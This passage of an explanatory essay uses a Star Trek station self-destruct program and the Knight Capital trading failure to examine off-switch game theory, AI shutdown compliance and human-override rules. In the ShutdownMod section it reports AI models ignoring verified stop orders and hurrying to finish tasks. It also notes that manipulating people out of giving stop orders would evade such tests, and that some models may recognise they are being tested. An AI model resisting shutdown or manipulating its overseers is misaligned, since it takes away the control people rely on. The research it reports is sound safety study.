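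When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending out orders because it received no signal that it had already bought or sold enough. The router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't send this information to the router.

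Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg too, so the fault spread to them.

This part of the story is the most like the episode. In both, somebody doing routine work on a computer sets off code that no longer has a purpose, and a reasonable attempt to stop it makes matters worse. Knight had also missed some warnings. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed such messages as alerts and people generally didn't read them. The previous October, leftover test data had got into live trading and cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking what else might go wrong, much as Sisko's crew seem to have done after the hidden weapon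 in "Babel".

Power Peg differs from Dukat's program in two important ways. It was broken, while Dukat's program works. It also didn't react to anything the staff did, and its fault spread because they had removed the code that kept it out of use. Dukat's program detects tampering and responds with a harsher measure.

Knight's staff were never locked out, either. They could have disconnected the router from the market, but they spent much of the 45 minutes looking for the cause. The SEC criticised the firm for giving them no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. On the station, by contrast, everyone agrees that the program must stop but nobody has the power to stop it.

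Knight is also a difficult case for Leveson's claim about requirements, because missing a server looks like an ordinary mistake in carrying out a plan. She could fairly reply that the plan itself was deficient, because Knight had no adequate control comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. Such a check could have caught the fault whatever its cause. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case. The SEC (2013) described it as its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

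### When does it pay to leave the switch alone?

Nobody at Knight had any reason to make the router impossible to stop, but Kell had a reason to take away Dukat's code. A simple model helps to show what was wrong with that reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is trying to do what is best for a person but may not know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person; announce its plan and wait, so that the person can either allow the action or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

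Suppose, using invented numbers, that destroying Terok Nor is worth +10 to the Cardassians if rebels hold it and −100 if they don't. If the program is 90% confident that there is a revolt, destroying the station at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average. If it first asks a well-informed officer, who will allow the destruction if there is a revolt and veto it otherwise, the −100 becomes zero and the average rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9. At 100% confidence, both choices are worth 10, so the program gains nothing by asking.

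The last column below is for an unreliable officer instead of the well-informed one. He still vetoes every mistaken destruction, but he also vetoes half of the justified ones, perhaps out of cowardice or because rebels are holding him at gunpoint.

| Confidence in a revolt | Act at once | Ask a well-informed officer | Ask the distrusted officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 8.9 | 9.9 | 4.95 |
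| 100% | 10 | 10 | 5 |

At 90% confidence, even the distrusted officer is worth asking, but at 99% only a well-informed one is. At 100%, any chance that the officer will veto a justified destruction is a reason to leave him out. This is Kell's position, since the program's rules cover only a revolt and he distrusted Dukat. If he had allowed for even a modest chance that the revolt was a false alarm, the same distrust would not have justified cancelling the code. The program does none of this arithmetic, since Dukat and Kell made the decision when they wrote its rules.

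Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses rationally, waiting for permission never leaves the robot worse off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether its action would do good or harm, because a rational person vetoes only harmful actions, which makes a veto useful information. If the robot is certain what the action is worth, it has reason to wait only if the person never makes a mistake.

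They also give a formula for when the robot's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². In simplified notation, the gain from deferring is σ²R − |μ|C, where R measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its real value, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty favours deferring as long as the person's choices track what is good. Deferring is less worthwhile when the robot is more confident that the action is good or bad, or when the person overrules it almost at random.

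Sometimes a machine is right to distrust the person using it. For example, it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) describes the balance designers have to strike. A robot that is too certain, and knows that the person is irrational, has less reason to let the person switch it off, but one that is too uncertain keeps asking and is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for people whose rationality is limited. It finds that a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

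The game has an important gap as a guide to the episode, because it assumes that the person holding the switch is the one whose interests count. The two thousand people on the station affect the Cardassians' payoffs only to the extent that killing them would cause trouble for Cardassia. A properly uncertain program would have deferred to Dukat, which would have protected the crew from Kell's rule but not from Dukat's demand for a garrison in return for shutting the program off.

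### How AI models differ from the program

An engineer with access to Dukat's program could, in principle, have read it line by line and found Kell's rule. Developers train an AI model on enormous amounts of text and many tasks instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can work out everything it will do by inspecting the result. Partly for this reason, Leveson argued in 2019 that AI should have no place in the command of nuclear weapons.

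Models can also use context that nobody planned for. If one had been running Terok Nor's defences, Sisko could have explained that the occupation was over, and the model could have checked his story against the station's logs. But a rebel might also have fooled it with the same story during the occupation. People can deceive a system that they can reason with, whereas Dukat's program was at least hard to persuade.

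In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven recent AI models stop when told to. They took recordings of AI agents and software developers at work, inserted an order to stop at various points, and recorded what each model did next. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' conversations. The rates varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download, disobeyed in 11.7% of cases on the second set of tasks, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 disobeyed in no more than 0.3% of cases in any setting.

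A model may have good reason to ignore an unexplained order to stop, because it may not be able to tell who gave the order, and attackers sometimes plant false instructions in material that a model will read. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave the models a way to check the order's digital signature. On the second set of tasks, Fable 5 had ignored 23% of the orders in earlier runs without the check, and it ignored none with it. But in the developers' conversations, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine.

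So the objection accounts for much of the disobedience, but not all. The models' stated reasons were often that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because it had almost used up its budget, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." It treated the order as a reason to hurry. This is a little like the way Dukat's program treats resistance, although Kimi usually complied with orders to stop, which the program never does.

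Dukat's command code closely resembles the signature check. This kind of authentication keeps impostors out, but it can't determine who should have the code.

The tests show only whether a model obeys an order that has already arrived, so a model that manipulated people into never giving the order would receive a perfect score. All the tasks involved software, and the models were pursuing goals they had just been given, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would behave if it had picked up harmful goals of its own in training. Some models may also have recognised the tests. Other AI models, acting as judges, rated the transcripts from the two sets of programming tasks as very likely to be tests, but were less sure about the developers' conversations.

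### Rules on human override

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Kell's rule instead prevents people from stopping the program.

The requirement is not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and policing, and the later one to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Act probably wouldn't cover Dukat's program, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes and isn't meant to cover software that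 only carries out rules written entirely by people.

Companies are also writing their own rules. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models, which BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links to growing concern in the industry about controlling future AI. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. According to THE Journal's report that month, the code ranks human control above finishing a task, and models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than break the rules to complete it. This directly addresses the excuse that the task comes first. But Microsoft can revise the draft at will, and had not yet used it to train a model when the draft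 was published.
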